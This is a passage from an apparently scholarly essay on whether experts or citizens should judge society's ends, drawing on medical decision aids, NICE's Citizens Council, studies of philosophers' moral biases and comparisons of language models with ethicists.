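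Brennan is therefore right that citizens cannot settle all their aims before experts contribute anything. This causes the most trouble for futarchy, because parliament has to put its weights into a formula that will later be applied to cases nobody had in mind. Christiano's division of labor doesn't require such a strict order. As Ivanković describes it, experts explain what they know at the beginning of public debate and help to design policies at the end. *The Division of Democratic Labor* similarly proposes that citizens rely on credentialed experts for the factual beliefs that bear on their judgments of distributive justice. Citizens can't choose sensibly between aims if they don't know what each would require them to give up, but the remedy is to tell them, not to let experts choose for them. England tried something like this for health care with its Citizens Council.

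Experts who tell citizens what each policy costs can influence which one they choose. In a country with 10 million households, a policy that costs $3 billion a year works out to $25 a month per household, and people may react differently to the two figures. Ivanković would bring in experts on how wording affects choices, who could rewrite a referendum question to remove anything likely to trigger a known bias. These experts can help people whose preferences the wording would distort, but they can't find a neutral wording for people who have no settled preference until someone asks.

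Someone must also decide which of a policy's effects to mention. Christiano observes that democracy is supposed to be impartial among many values, but that it is hard to say whether people have become better informed without assuming something about what matters to them. A leaflet about the meat tax that listed food prices and left out chickens would inform Helen, who worried about poor households, but not Ruth, who worried about chickens. Christiano admits that his own plan to give workers more say in their firms may favor economic issues over others. Competition among parties and civic groups reduces this problem, since Ruth can get her facts from people who share her concern.

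Knowing the trade-offs between aims does not tell experts which trade-offs are worth making. An economist may be able to tell the country that closing its coal plants would lower its income score by 5 points and raise its health score by 12. That doesn't make her better than a miner or a child's asthma nurse at judging whether the country should accept the trade-off. Brennan would still doubt the miner's judgment, because he thinks that most citizens reason badly about values too, but informing people about trade-offs would not fix that.

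## What happened when medicine gave the facts to experts and the values to everyone else?

Medicine has tried this division of labor in individual consultations, where doctors explain the options and patients say what matters to them. England has also tried it for a whole health service, by asking a panel of ordinary people how to choose between treatments that the National Health Service (NHS) cannot all afford.

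### Why a doctor's knowledge doesn't settle the treatment

In 1973 Robert Veatch, a medical ethicist at the Hastings Center, gave the name "generalization of expertise" to the common mistake of assuming that an expert on the science of a subject is also an expert on the value judgments it raises. An oncologist may know that chemotherapy would lower a patient's risk of dying within ten years from 12 percent to 10 percent, but her training doesn't qualify her to judge whether that reduction is worth six months of nausea to a man who wants to spend the summer walking in the Alps.

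In later work, Veatch argued that every clinical decision includes a judgment about what would be best for the patient, and that doctors can almost never claim to know this. He argued separately that patients who can make their own decisions have a right to do so. Because that right is a matter of authority rather than competence, evidence about how well doctors judge doesn't affect it.

"Almost never" seems too strong. Nearly everyone with a broken wrist wants it set, and a doctor may know whether a patient she has treated for twenty years would want a feeding tube. But she would know this from listening to him, not from her medical training, so another doctor would have to ask him.

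### Do doctors know what their patients want?

Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012) argue in *Patients' preferences matter* that doctors are often wrong about what patients want and rarely find out. They tell the story of Susan, a 78-year-old with heart failure whose surgeon insists on removing her cancerous breast. After the operation, she talks to a friend her age who chose hormone therapy instead because she expected to die of something else before the cancer harmed her. Susan would also have refused surgery if she had known about this option. Her doctor diagnosed the cancer correctly but made the wrong "preference diagnosis", the report's term for a doctor's inference of what a patient would choose if fully informed.

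This is close to the estimate made in modeled participation. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012), a shorter version of the report, recommends that doctors begin with data on what other patients want and what well-informed patients choose. But doctors would then talk to the patient, and a patient who understands her options and chooses according to her priorities needs no preference diagnosis. The doctor's estimate is for patients who ask what to do, and they can reject it.

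The most striking evidence in Mulley and colleagues' report is about breast cancer. Doctors believed that 71 percent of patients would rate keeping their breast as a top priority, but only 7 percent of patients did. These percentages seem to describe very few people. They appear to come from a survey in *Decision Making About Breast Cancer Treatment*, a conference presentation by Lee, Levin and Sepucha (2008), because the numbers of people surveyed fit all four breast cancer percentages that the report quotes. In the survey, health care providers and breast cancer survivors rated facts and goals and picked the three most important.

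| Top priority | Providers' view of patients | Patients | Numbers that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the breast | 71% | 7% | 10 of 14 providers, 1 of 15 patients |
| Living as long as possible | 96% | 59% | 26 of 27 providers, 10 of 17 patients |

If one person in a random sample of 15 names a goal, the 95 percent confidence interval for the whole population runs from 0.2 to 32 percent. In a later survey of 440 patients, reported in *Measuring decision quality* (Sepucha, Belkora and colleagues, 2012), at least 30 percent put keeping the breast among their top three goals. Providers may still overestimate how much patients care about appearance. In the small survey, 87 percent of providers but only 35 percent of patients thought it very important to know how satisfied women are with the way their breast looks after treatment. But the evidence doesn't reliably support a gap as large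 as 71 percent to 7 percent.

Some of the other gaps may not reflect misjudgment. For example, 87 percent of survivors said that preserving fertility was not important to their decision about further treatment after surgery, while only 4 percent of providers said so. Perhaps most of the survivors were too old to have children and the providers were thinking of younger patients. The survey compared the two groups, not each provider with her own patients.

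Even a correct average wouldn't help a doctor much, because she would still have to find out how much each patient cares about keeping her breast. In the larger survey, women who had a lumpectomy, which removes only the tumor and some tissue around it, rated the importance of keeping the breast at 6.6 out of 10 on average. Women who had a mastectomy, which removes the whole breast, rated it at 3.0.

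The same survey found that 89 percent of women had the operation that their goals predicted, which suggests that cases like Susan's are less common than Mulley and colleagues fear. But the researchers had fitted their prediction to the same women's choices. They also asked about goals about two and a half years after diagnosis, by which time women may have come to prefer the operation they'd had. On average, the women got only 53 percent of the factual questions right, and only 57 percent knew that women live equally long after a mastectomy and after a lumpectomy with radiation. A woman who wanted a mastectomy for peace of mind may have had the operation that matched her goal, but had that goal only because she thought a mastectomy would help her live longer.

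Differences in treatment between places are another sign that something besides patients' values determines their care. In 2010, doctors in some parts of England were almost ten times as likely as doctors in others to widen the arteries of patients with stable angina, a kind of chest pain. People's values are unlikely to differ that much from one district to the next. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* attributes the variation to uncertainty about what patients want and what treatments do, which leaves doctors to use whatever is available locally.

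### What happens when patients get the facts?

A patient decision aid is a booklet, video or website that explains the options for a medical decision, describes their benefits and harms, and helps patients work out how much they care about each. The latest review of these aids by Cochrane, an organization that pools the results of medical trials, is *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024). It covers 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants facing 71 different decisions.

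Compared with people who received usual care, people who used an aid scored about 12 points higher on knowledge tests marked out of 100 and were nearly twice as likely to judge the risks accurately. They also felt clearer about their values. In the 21 trials that measured it, they were about 75 percent more likely to make a choice that matched their informed values, though the reviewers are less certain of this result than the others. They did not regret their decisions any less.

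The review's summary gives no overall figure for how the aids changed people's choice of treatment. Such a figure might not mean much, because a good aid could make one treatment more popular and another less. But some trials found large changes. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* describes the first two in the table, and Sepucha and Belkora (2010) describe the third in *Importance of Decision Quality in Breast Cancer Care*.

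| Treatment | Usual care | With a decision aid |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery for abnormal menstrual bleeding | 48% had it | 38% had it |
| Surgery for stable angina | 75% preferred it | 58% preferred it |
| Chemotherapy for early breast cancer | 87% chose it | 57% chose it |

An older version of the Cochrane review also found that decision aids reduced people's desire for elective surgery by about 20 percent. Mulley and colleagues hoped that the NHS could save billions of pounds this way, but the 2024 review says researchers still need to study the effect on costs.

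Most of these patients had probably not changed their values. In one American study, nearly 90 percent of patients with stable heart disease believed that widening their arteries would make a heart attack less likely, although it doesn't. A patient who declines the procedure after learning this still wants to avoid a heart attack as much as before.

Facts may not explain all of the change, though. In the trial on menstrual bleeding, the women also had an interview to clarify what they wanted. The interview could help a woman recognize what she already cared about, but, like the road safety questions in Tversky's experiment, it could also help create a preference she didn't have before.

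*Which eligible breast conservation patients choose mastectomy* (2011) describes a center that shows a 55-minute video to women who could have either breast-conserving surgery or a mastectomy. The video explains the options and includes women who chose each. Afterward, 98 percent of the patients knew that their chance of survival was the same either way, yet 35 percent chose a mastectomy. They differed from the others in what they valued. If every woman had received the operation that most informed women choose, about a third would have had the one they didn't want.

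Patients who decide for themselves still depend on someone else to choose which facts they hear. *The Quality of Decisions About Breast Cancer Surgery* (Lee, Belkora and colleagues, 2011) found that providers mentioned the advantages of lumpectomy to 86 percent of patients but the advantages of mastectomy to only 50 percent. Some women may have chosen lumpectomy because they heard its advantages but not those of mastectomy.

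### Values for a whole health service

Patients have authority over their own treatment partly because it affects their own lives. That reason can't settle whether a health service should spend a million pounds on cancer drugs or on new hips, because money spent on some patients can't be spent on others. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on these choices.

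NICE compares treatments by their cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) gained. One QALY is a year in perfect health, or two years at half of perfect health. In the early 2000s, NICE was unlikely to reject a treatment as too expensive if it cost less than about £15,000 per QALY, and it needed special reasons to accept one that cost more than about £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY.

In *National Institute for Clinical Excellence and its value judgments* (2004), Rawlins, the chair of NICE, and Culyer, its former vice chair, explained how NICE divided the work. They wrote that its experts would make scientific value judgments, such as how far to trust a weak study, but that NICE had "no particular legitimacy" to decide the social values of the people the NHS serves.

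NICE's decision on the leukemia drug imatinib depended on a judgment about fairness that no clinical trial could have settled. NICE approved the drug for patients in the final phase of the disease, although it cost about £49,000 per quality-adjusted life year. It had already approved the drug for earlier phases, and thought it unfair to refuse it to people who had reached the final phase without being offered it.

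To find out what the public thought about such questions, NICE set up a Citizens Council in 2002. It chose 30 members from a large number of volunteers so that the council would reflect the makeup of the population, but the members did not represent any group. They served for three years, with a third retiring each year. At each meeting, they heard from NICE's staff and outside experts, questioned them, and discussed the issue among themselves.

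An early question was whether a patient's age should matter. The Council advised NICE to consider age when it indicates how risky or beneficial a treatment would be, but not to be more generous to people just because they are young or have a particular role in society. NICE already treated a QALY as equally valuable whoever received it, so this advice mostly supported what it was doing.

### What the Council said about severe illness

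In 2008, NICE asked its Citizens Council whether it should take the severity of a disease into account. If so, NICE's committees could either consider severity alongside the other evidence or build it into the calculation, for example by giving more weight to a QALY gained by someone very ill. The Council's *Quality Adjusted Life Years (QALYs) and the severity of illness* (2008) describes how 26 members reached their answer.

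The members did not keep to questions of value. One began by asking what "severity" meant, and NICE's clinical director replied that NICE had no agreed definition and they would have to discuss it. Some members thought a disease was severe if it threatened a person's life, others if it stopped the person from living normally. Members also asked how the two options differed, where the figures behind the QALY came from, and whether the QALY already allowed for severity.

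At the start, 20 members said that NICE should take severity into account, three said it shouldn't, and three didn't know. Only six were ready to say how, and they split evenly. By the end, 24 of the 26 thought that severity should count, and all 24 wanted committees to use their judgment instead of a formula. What the members learned seems to have had little effect on whether they thought severity should count and much more on how they thought it should, though they may also have influenced one another.

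The QALY itself caused the most trouble. NICE calculates it from a questionnaire about mobility, pain, anxiety and the like, and scores the answers using what members of the public said in a survey about different states of health. When Council members filled in the questionnaire, a wheelchair user who was plainly enjoying her life got a score below zero, meaning she would be better off dead. NICE's adviser said the scores were meant to describe whole societies, not individuals. The Council answered that the questionnaire was too blunt and suggested giving more weight to people who have lived with the conditions.

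Another member saw that a higher score could work against disabled people by making it harder to justify treatments that would help them. This is true of some treatments but not others. Suppose a treatment costs £10,000 and works for a year.

| Effect of the treatment | Cost per QALY if her score is 0.1 | Cost per QALY if her score is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Raises her score to 0.8 | £14,300 | £50,000 |
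| Keeps her alive with the same score | £100,000 | £16,700 |

A low score makes it easier to justify improving a disabled person's health and harder to justify saving her life. Whether that is acceptable is a question of value, but nobody could answer it, or think to ask it, without knowing how the calculation works. The members who asked about facts were therefore doing what NICE had invited them to do. They also found a value judgment about disabled people's lives in what looked like a technical measurement.

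### How much difference did the Council make?

*Reframing citizen deliberation*, a chapter of the 2006 book *Citizens at the Centre*, gives a mixed verdict on the first four meetings. Members enjoyed them, and several looked for other ways to take part in public decisions. NICE was unsure at first what to do with the reports but found uses for them. But anyone who hoped to learn from the reports what ordinary citizens value, and how they reconciled their values by reasoning together, would be disappointed.

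The later report on severity has a similar gap. It says that severe illness should count but not how much, which is what a committee would most need to know before approving an expensive drug. The Council's members gave no formula because they thought one would be rigid and hard for the public to understand, and might count severity twice. But Christiano's division of labor requires citizens to choose trade-offs definite enough to guide policy, and the Council left this one to committees of clinicians, managers, economists and patients' advocates.

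NICE also gave the Council only indirect influence. Haslam (2016) explains in *The NICE Citizens Council and the role of social value judgements* that the Council had no direct input into guidance on any particular treatment. Its advice went to NICE's board, which could include it in *Social Value Judgements*, a document of principles that all guidance had to follow. Shah, Cookson and colleagues (2011) report in *NICE's social value judgements about equity in health and health care* that the board also drew on government policy, research, public consultations and its committees' experience. They found that NICE's principles about fairness were less specific than those about cost-effectiveness, and that NICE gave committees little guidance on how to weigh one against the other.

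NICE also had evidence on severity from outside the Council. Two research projects it helped fund concluded in 2008 that the public probably did want some QALYs to count for more than others, though the researchers were unsure how to set the weights. By 2016, when Haslam chaired NICE, the Council met only once a year and had produced its latest report in 2014. NICE replaced *Social Value Judgements* with new principles in 2020. In 2022, it began multiplying QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7 for the most severe conditions, the kind of formula the Council had advised against.

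## Are some people better judges of ends, and would that entitle them to decide?

NICE chose the members of its Citizens Council to resemble the population. It could instead have looked for people who are unusually good at thinking about fairness. Whether such people exist is a separate question from whether they should have final authority.

### The case for experts on ends

Plato thought a society could produce people who judge ends better than others do. In the *Republic*, he compares democracy to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm and dismiss the one man who understands navigation as a useless stargazer. His future rulers would study mathematics for ten years and philosophical argument for five, hold junior offices for fifteen, and rule from the age of fifty, once they understood what goodness is. The ship comparison understates what he claimed for them, because a navigator only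 needs to know how to reach a destination, while these rulers would also know which destination to choose.

In *Moral Experts* (1972), Peter Singer made a more modest claim. Leading philosophers of the time often denied that moral philosophers knew more about right and wrong than other people. Gilbert Ryle, for example, argued that knowing the difference between right and wrong involves caring about it, and that an honest man is not an expert at anything. Singer replied that caring is not enough when values conflict. If a rich man overpays you by mistake, you could tell him or give the money to famine relief. Someone who cares about both honesty and hungry people still has to work out what to do.

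Singer's example of working out a moral question is whether to eat meat. You would need facts about what animals feel, how farmers treat them, and how a vegetarian diet affects people's health and the food supply. You would have to decide which facts matter, combine them with your moral views, and make sure your liking for meat didn't bias you. Singer concluded that someone who knows moral concepts and arguments, and has plenty of time, should reach a well-founded answer more often than someone who doesn't.

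Part of this expertise is factual knowledge, which Ruth, the voter who wanted to tax meat to spare animals pain, could get from a good leaflet. The rest is skill. She would need to notice when a principle she applies to dogs also covers pigs, and to know the objections others have raised to her view. She would also need enough imagination to see what the tax would mean for a family that already skips meals, and enough impartiality to care about that family as much as her own. People clearly differ in these abilities, and the same person can have one without another, as when someone is perfectly consistent but has no idea what other people's lives are like.

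Jason Brennan thinks most voters lack this skill. On Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he argues that bias, partisanship and weak incentives affect people's thinking about values as much as their thinking about facts. A voter loses nothing by supporting harsh prison sentences she has never thought through, just as she loses nothing by being wrong about the crime rate. Brennan adds that many students in introductory political philosophy courses don't understand even the most basic issues, although their grades depend on it.

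The argument about incentives is good, but it applies to philosophers too, since their votes are no more likely than anyone else's to decide an election. The argument about students is weaker. An exam in political philosophy mainly tests whether students can understand and explain theories. A student who fails it may still be good at judging how much of her own career to give up to look after her father.

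### What would a ruling expert need?

In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture he gave in Chile during Pinochet's dictatorship, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1985) considered decisions about nuclear weapons, which seem to need experts more than any others. He called rule by a wise elite "guardianship", and argued that guardians would need moral understanding, knowledge of how to achieve things, and the will to pursue the public good instead of their own. The people who made American nuclear policy had, at best, only the knowledge. Knowing how missiles work doesn't help anyone decide whether a country may threaten to kill millions of civilians to prevent a war, or whether it should retaliate after its own cities have been destroyed. Dahl suspected that specializing in such weapons might even dull a person's moral sense.

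Dahl argued that no existing discipline combines the moral and practical knowledge that governing requires. He was replying to the suggestion that strategists might study ethics, or that philosophers might study missiles. He proposed that anyone who claims to have both kinds of knowledge should state their policies in a dozen fields and let specialists in each field examine the answers.

Dahl also thought that some choices have no expert answer. In his example, one strategy makes nuclear war unlikely, but a war would kill almost everyone in the country, while another makes war more likely but would limit the deaths to a quarter of the population. Dahl gives no probabilities, but if they were 5 percent and 20 percent, the expected number of deaths would be about the same. Someone who thinks the end of a whole society is a loss beyond the deaths themselves would choose the second strategy,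 while someone who most wanted to avoid any nuclear war would choose the first. An expert could point out that the expected deaths are about equal, which many people wouldn't notice, but this would not settle the choice.

Dahl had further objections that would apply even to wise guardians. The people could not take power back from them without a revolution, and he agreed with Lord Acton that power tends to corrupt. Only the guardians would have the freedom to help make the laws they lived under. An ideal democracy would give everyone that freedom, so Dahl preferred it even to ideal guardianship.

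The philosopher Philip Kitcher denies that there are any ethical experts. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he describes ethics as something people invented long ago to reduce the conflicts that arose when members of small groups ignored one another's needs. On this account, philosophers can't discover moral truths that exist independently of human life. They can only offer suggestions in a discussion in which everyone has a say. Kitcher judges ethical claims by what people would agree on if they had no false beliefs about the world and took one another's wishes seriously, rather than by what they actually agree on. Some people already come closer to meeting these conditions than others, so his view allows that some are better judges, but not that anyone's judgment settles the matter.

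### How could anyone recognize a moral expert?

People who know nothing about chess or surgery can still see who wins a game or which patients recover. Nobody can check a judgment about euthanasia this way, because deciding whether it is correct requires another moral judgment. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, cites this as a reason not to rely on experts to say which moral beliefs are true. Even if one group formed true moral beliefs more often than others, there would be no generally reliable way to identify it.

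We can look to history for people who judged ends well, but we have to use our own values to identify them. In the 1780s, Jeremy Bentham argued that animals' suffering mattered and that homosexuality should not be a crime, long before most people agreed. He looks like an expert only to people who now agree with him. Someone who still thinks homosexuality should be a crime would draw the opposite conclusion from the same record.

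Some parts of the skill are easier to check. An outsider can notice that a supposed expert contradicts herself, has never heard the main objection to her view, or always sides with her friends. Such tests can rule people out but can't rank those who pass. Two philosophers could both be consistent, well read, imaginative and impartial, and still disagree about whether to kill one person to save five.

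Mintz-Woo distinguishes two kinds of moral expert. A strong moral expert knows which moral position is correct and what follows from it. A weak moral expert knows what follows from each of several positions that might be correct. He argues that philosophers are well placed to be weak moral experts, and that this is enough to make them useful to the public. A weak moral expert could point out to Ruth that her principle may cover wasps too, and leave her to decide whether to accept this or change the principle. This makes the recognition problem less serious, because people can often follow an argument they could not have come up with.

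### Why not take an expert's word for it?

Suppose Ruth asks a vet whether fish feel pain and believes the answer. Nobody would find this strange. Now suppose she knows all the facts about fish, asks a philosopher whether it is wrong to eat them, and stops eating them because he says it is, although she has no idea why it would be wrong. Sarah McGrath discusses cases of this kind in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009). If there are truths about morality and some people know more of them than others, it is puzzling that deferring to those people seems odder than deferring to a vet.

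It may seem odder partly because Ruth has good evidence that vets know about fish and much less evidence that this philosopher knows about right and wrong. Alison Hills gives another explanation in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). She thinks people should try to understand why things are right or wrong, as well as have true beliefs about them. Ruth has a rule about fish but doesn't understand the reason for it, so she won't know what to do about shrimp. Hills also argues that people who do the right thing only because someone told them to don't deserve full moral credit for it.

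David Enoch replies in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that this can put the person deciding ahead of the people the decision could harm. A man might tend to support wars when they begin and regret it later, while his friend usually judges them correctly from the start. If he ignores his friend for the sake of his own moral understanding, he accepts a higher risk of supporting the killing of innocent people.

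Enoch's argument is strongest for decisions that affect other people, as votes do. But the man in Enoch's example chose which friend to trust, and he had unusually good evidence, since his later judgments kept agreeing with the friend's earlier ones. He can also stop deferring whenever he likes. He may have a duty to listen to his friend, but that doesn't entitle the friend to vote for him, or the government to decide which friend he should trust.

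### Do philosophers judge better than other people?

If anyone has the skill Singer described, we would expect moral philosophers to have it. Some evidence suggests that philosophers reason unusually well. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, mention a study in which philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence much better than other groups, including schoolteachers. In another, philosophers did better on simple math problems with a tempting wrong answer.

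Philosophers' moral judgments seem less impressive. In an earlier experiment, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman varied the order in which people read moral dilemmas. The order affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers accepted afterward.

The 2015 experiment tested whether greater expertise or more careful thought would reduce such effects. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one dilemma, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker in front of the boxcar. People can reasonably disagree about whether these acts are equally bad, but their answer shouldn't depend on which they read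 about first. Among all participants, 45 percent gave the acts the same rating if they read about pushing first, but only 24 percent did if they read about it second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that philosophers were less susceptible. Among professors who specialized in ethics, who read either this pair or a similar one with a trapdoor, the figures were 56 and 26 percent.

The participants also answered a version of a problem that Dahl had used against guardianship thirty years earlier. In it, a disease will kill 800 people unless the government acts. One program would save 200 of them for certain, while the other has a one in four chance of saving everyone but would otherwise save nobody. Some participants read how many people each program would save, and others read how many would die. The table includes a similar problem about a nuclear accident.

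| Wording | Philosophers who chose the gamble | Others who chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| How many people would be saved | 32% | 43% |
| How many people would die | 79% | 83% |

The wording must have determined the answer for at least 47 percent of the philosophers. Those who said they were experts on such problems were affected as much as the rest, and so were those who were told to consider other descriptions of the case and had to wait before answering.

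A later study was slightly more favorable to philosophers. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022), Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. The ethicists showed some of these biases too, but in some cases did slightly better than the laypeople.

These experiments measure quick reactions to short stories, and a philosopher who has spent years on a problem may be harder to sway. Schwitzgebel and Cushman admit they would not expect the order of the stories to influence Judith Jarvis Thomson much, since she wrote some of the best-known work on runaway trolleys. But philosophers still disagree after years of work. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, surveyed 1,785 of them, 23 percent of those they invited. The table shows how many accepted or leaned toward each answer.

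| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Which moral theory is right? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| Is it permissible to eat meat in ordinary circumstances? | Yes 48%, no 45% |
| Should you divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five? | Yes 63%, no 13% |
| Should you push a man off a bridge to save five people? | No 56%, yes 22% |

Consequentialists judge acts by their results, deontologists emphasize duties and rights, and virtue ethicists start from what makes a person good. The philosophers surveyed could choose more than one theory, but whichever of the three is right, most of them don't accept it. Specialists disagree too. Among those who work on moral theory, 49 percent thought it wrong to eat meat, hardly more than among philosophers in general. Singer had used the question of eating meat to show how moral experts would think.

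Dahl thought that guardians would need virtue as well as knowledge, but even when ethicists reach a conclusion, they may not act on it. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that 60 percent of ethicists thought it was bad to eat the meat of mammals, compared with 45 percent of other philosophers. But the ethicists were about as likely as the others to have eaten some at their last evening meal.

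Disagreement among philosophers doesn't prove that none of them knows the answer. Surveys also concentrate on controversial questions, and hardly any philosopher would defend slavery. But hardly anyone else would either, so people don't need an expert to tell them it is wrong. They would want an expert's help with the questions on which philosophers disagree.

### How do AI systems compare with ethicists?

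Researchers have recently compared moral advice from ethicists and language models, often using The Ethicist, a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' dilemmas. In Dillion, Mondal and colleagues' *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), people rated advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The researchers recruited 900 raters online, according to Scientific American.

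Laypeople might miss mistakes that an expert would notice, so *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) included 17 academics and clergy among its raters. Eleven of these experts had to choose between Appiah's advice and GPT-4's without knowing which was which. They preferred GPT-4's 55.5 percent of the time, which could easily be chance. In a larger experiment with laypeople, 73 percent of those who had seen no advice said they would rather have a human expert's. Among those who read both and knew which was which, only 53 percent preferred the human's.

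*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models with philosophers and laypeople on new dilemmas that mixed morally important details with irrelevant ones. Three of the six models were worse than laypeople at picking out the important details. The philosophers were no better than laypeople at any of the five tasks, which included weighing the details and reaching a conclusion. However, the study compared the best of three philosophers' answers to each dilemma with the best of about five laypeople's, which gave the laypeople an advantage. The judges were also laypeople, so they may not have recognized better reasoning.

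Other researchers have tried to set a standard in advance. For *MoReBench* (2025), experts in moral philosophy listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. Leading models left out more than a quarter of these points when they analyzed the dilemmas. But when Zhu and Lazar asked three of these models to write such lists themselves, in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), the lists included 84 to 89 percent of the experts' points. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, managed 86 percent, more than Google's much more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro. This suggests that listing the relevant considerations is not the hard part of moral judgment, since Ruth and Helen could have written the same list and still disagreed about the meat tax.

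Models can also give advice that people like while being swayed by irrelevant details, much as philosophers can reason well and still react to wording. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes models that had an even stronger preference than people for doing nothing over acting. The models also tended to favor one answer to yes-or-no questions, a bias people did not share. Newer models may well have fewer of these biases, but researchers would still have to judge the models' advice against somebody's opinion, because nobody has a verified set of correct moral answers.

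The choice of whose opinion to use matters. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned how to advise doctors by using a medical ethicist's judgments. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so its advice only estimated what one ethicist would say.

### Would knowing better entitle anyone to decide?

David Estlund's point about experts and bosses was that even if some people judge ends better than others, and we could identify them, it wouldn't follow that they may rule. Anyone who gives them power over others has to justify it, and in *On Christiano's The Constitution of Equality* (2009), Estlund says that the justification must be acceptable to all reasonable, or "qualified", points of view. A point of view can be qualified even if it is mistaken, so a person's claim to moral wisdom could be true and still give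 them no authority. But some objections don't count, such as a man's objection to a government only because it has women in it.

Cavaliere, Devolder and Giubilini (2019), in *Regulating Genome Editing*, consider a case in which people might raise such an objection. Governments have to decide whether to let scientists edit the genes of human embryos, and citizens disagree deeply about it. Experts could put aside people's intuitive reactions and work out which rules everyone would accept if they reasoned impartially. Experts who followed the psychologist Joshua Greene would choose the rules that produced the most happiness. But someone who believes that embryos have a right to life could understand this reasoning and still deny that people who think this way are the wisest. Cavaliere and colleagues object that the procedure excludes the people it affects, who may then stop trusting the experts.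 They prefer a democratic process that uses expert advice.

Thomas Christiano, who wants citizens to choose society's ends, thinks Estlund's standard is unfair to people whose proposals it blocks. He imagines Julie, who reasonably believes employers should hire strictly on qualifications. If other people's reasonable objections prevent a law requiring this, she has to live under rules she rejects. Estlund answers that the law would force employers to do something, whereas blocking it forces nothing on Julie. This answer works for hiring, but not for a health service that has already collected its taxes. Whichever patients it treats, it will spend some people's money in a way they reasonably oppose. In such cases, the standard may still help us work out who should decide, but it can't settle what they should choose.

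Christiano's own argument starts from the principle that everyone's well-being matters equally. He thinks that a government must treat people's interests equally and that people must be able to see that it does. Because people disagree about what equal treatment requires, they can't see this from the laws themselves, but they can see whether everyone has an equal say in making them. If some people had more say, others could reasonably doubt that their own interests counted equally.

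Estlund is not convinced that giving educated people extra votes means treating their interests as more important. Mill wanted them to have extra votes because he thought they had better judgment, and Britain gave many graduates a second vote until the middle of the twentieth century. Other citizens can doubt that graduates will judge well without accusing the government of bias.

Christiano's argument is more convincing for judgments about ends than for judgments about means. A miner can accept that an engineer knows better whether a tunnel is safe without feeling that his own life counts for less. But suppose the government gives less weight to his opinion on how many mining jobs to give up for cleaner air. He knows what losing a job does to a family and a town, and may consider it more important than a graduate would. If his judgment counts for less, jobs like his will probably count for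 less too, even if nobody intended that.

### Are people owed a competent decision?

Equality cannot be the only thing that matters in choosing how to make decisions, because governments could treat everyone equally by tossing a coin. Estlund uses this example to argue that democracy's authority depends partly on its tendency to make good decisions. Epistocrats can use the same point to argue that those who know more should have more power.

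In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), Brennan compares voters to a jury. If jurors ignore the evidence, or convict a man because they dislike how he looks, they wrong him even if he is guilty. He didn't choose them, and their verdict could take away his freedom. Voters also have power over people who never agreed to it, so Brennan argues that those people have a right to a competent decision, and that having an equal vote doesn't entitle anyone to decide carelessly.

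This is a serious challenge to the view that a right to an equal say settles the matter, and it also applies to value judgments. We can call a decision about ends incompetent if the people who made it didn't know what its effects would be, contradicted themselves from one case to the next, or never considered some of the people it would harm. We can recognize these faults without knowing what the right decision would have been, just as we can fault a jury for sleeping through a trial without knowing whether the defendant was guilty.

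But the comparison with juries doesn't support giving more power to the best judges. Courts choose jurors more or less at random, rather than selecting law professors or the people who score highest on a test. They make jurors listen to both sides and exclude anyone with a stake in the case. If most voters think as carelessly about values as Brennan says, one remedy is to let more of them decide under similar conditions. NICE's Citizens Council heard evidence in this way, though it could only advise. Giving such panels real power would take some power away from other voters, which would also need to be justified, but it wouldn't require identifying the wisest citizens.

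Better judges are easier to identify on some subjects than on others. Fabienne Peter, in *Democracy or Decision-Making by Experts?*, argues that democracy may be out of place when experts know the answer and we can trust the government to act on it, especially if a mistake would do serious harm. She thinks the case for democracy is strong when experts disagree. Ethicists disagree much more about whether people may eat meat than engineers do about whether a bridge will hold.

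Someone building a model to correct voters' moral reasoning would face the same difficulty. To find out what Omar would think about meat if he reasoned better about ends, the modeler needs examples of people who reason well. If the examples are ethicists, the modeler must decide whether to use the 49 percent who think eating meat is wrong or some of the others.

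## Is idealizing someone's values the same as correcting their beliefs?

Idealizing a person's values means replacing their actual attitudes with those they would have under improved conditions. For example, a modeler who wants to know what Omar would think about meat if he reasoned better could estimate what he would value with more knowledge, more time to think and without the faults he dislikes in himself. This uses Omar himself as the standard, so the modeler doesn't have to pick an ethicist for him to imitate. The usual examples involve someone who has a fact wrong, which makes idealization look no more controversial than correcting a factual mistake.

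### The diamond in the other box

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines Fred choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked without helping him.

Yudkowsky gives several explanations of what has gone wrong. Fred will be disappointed when he opens box A and will wish he had chosen box B. He would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. And he wanted the box with the diamond in it, not box A itself.

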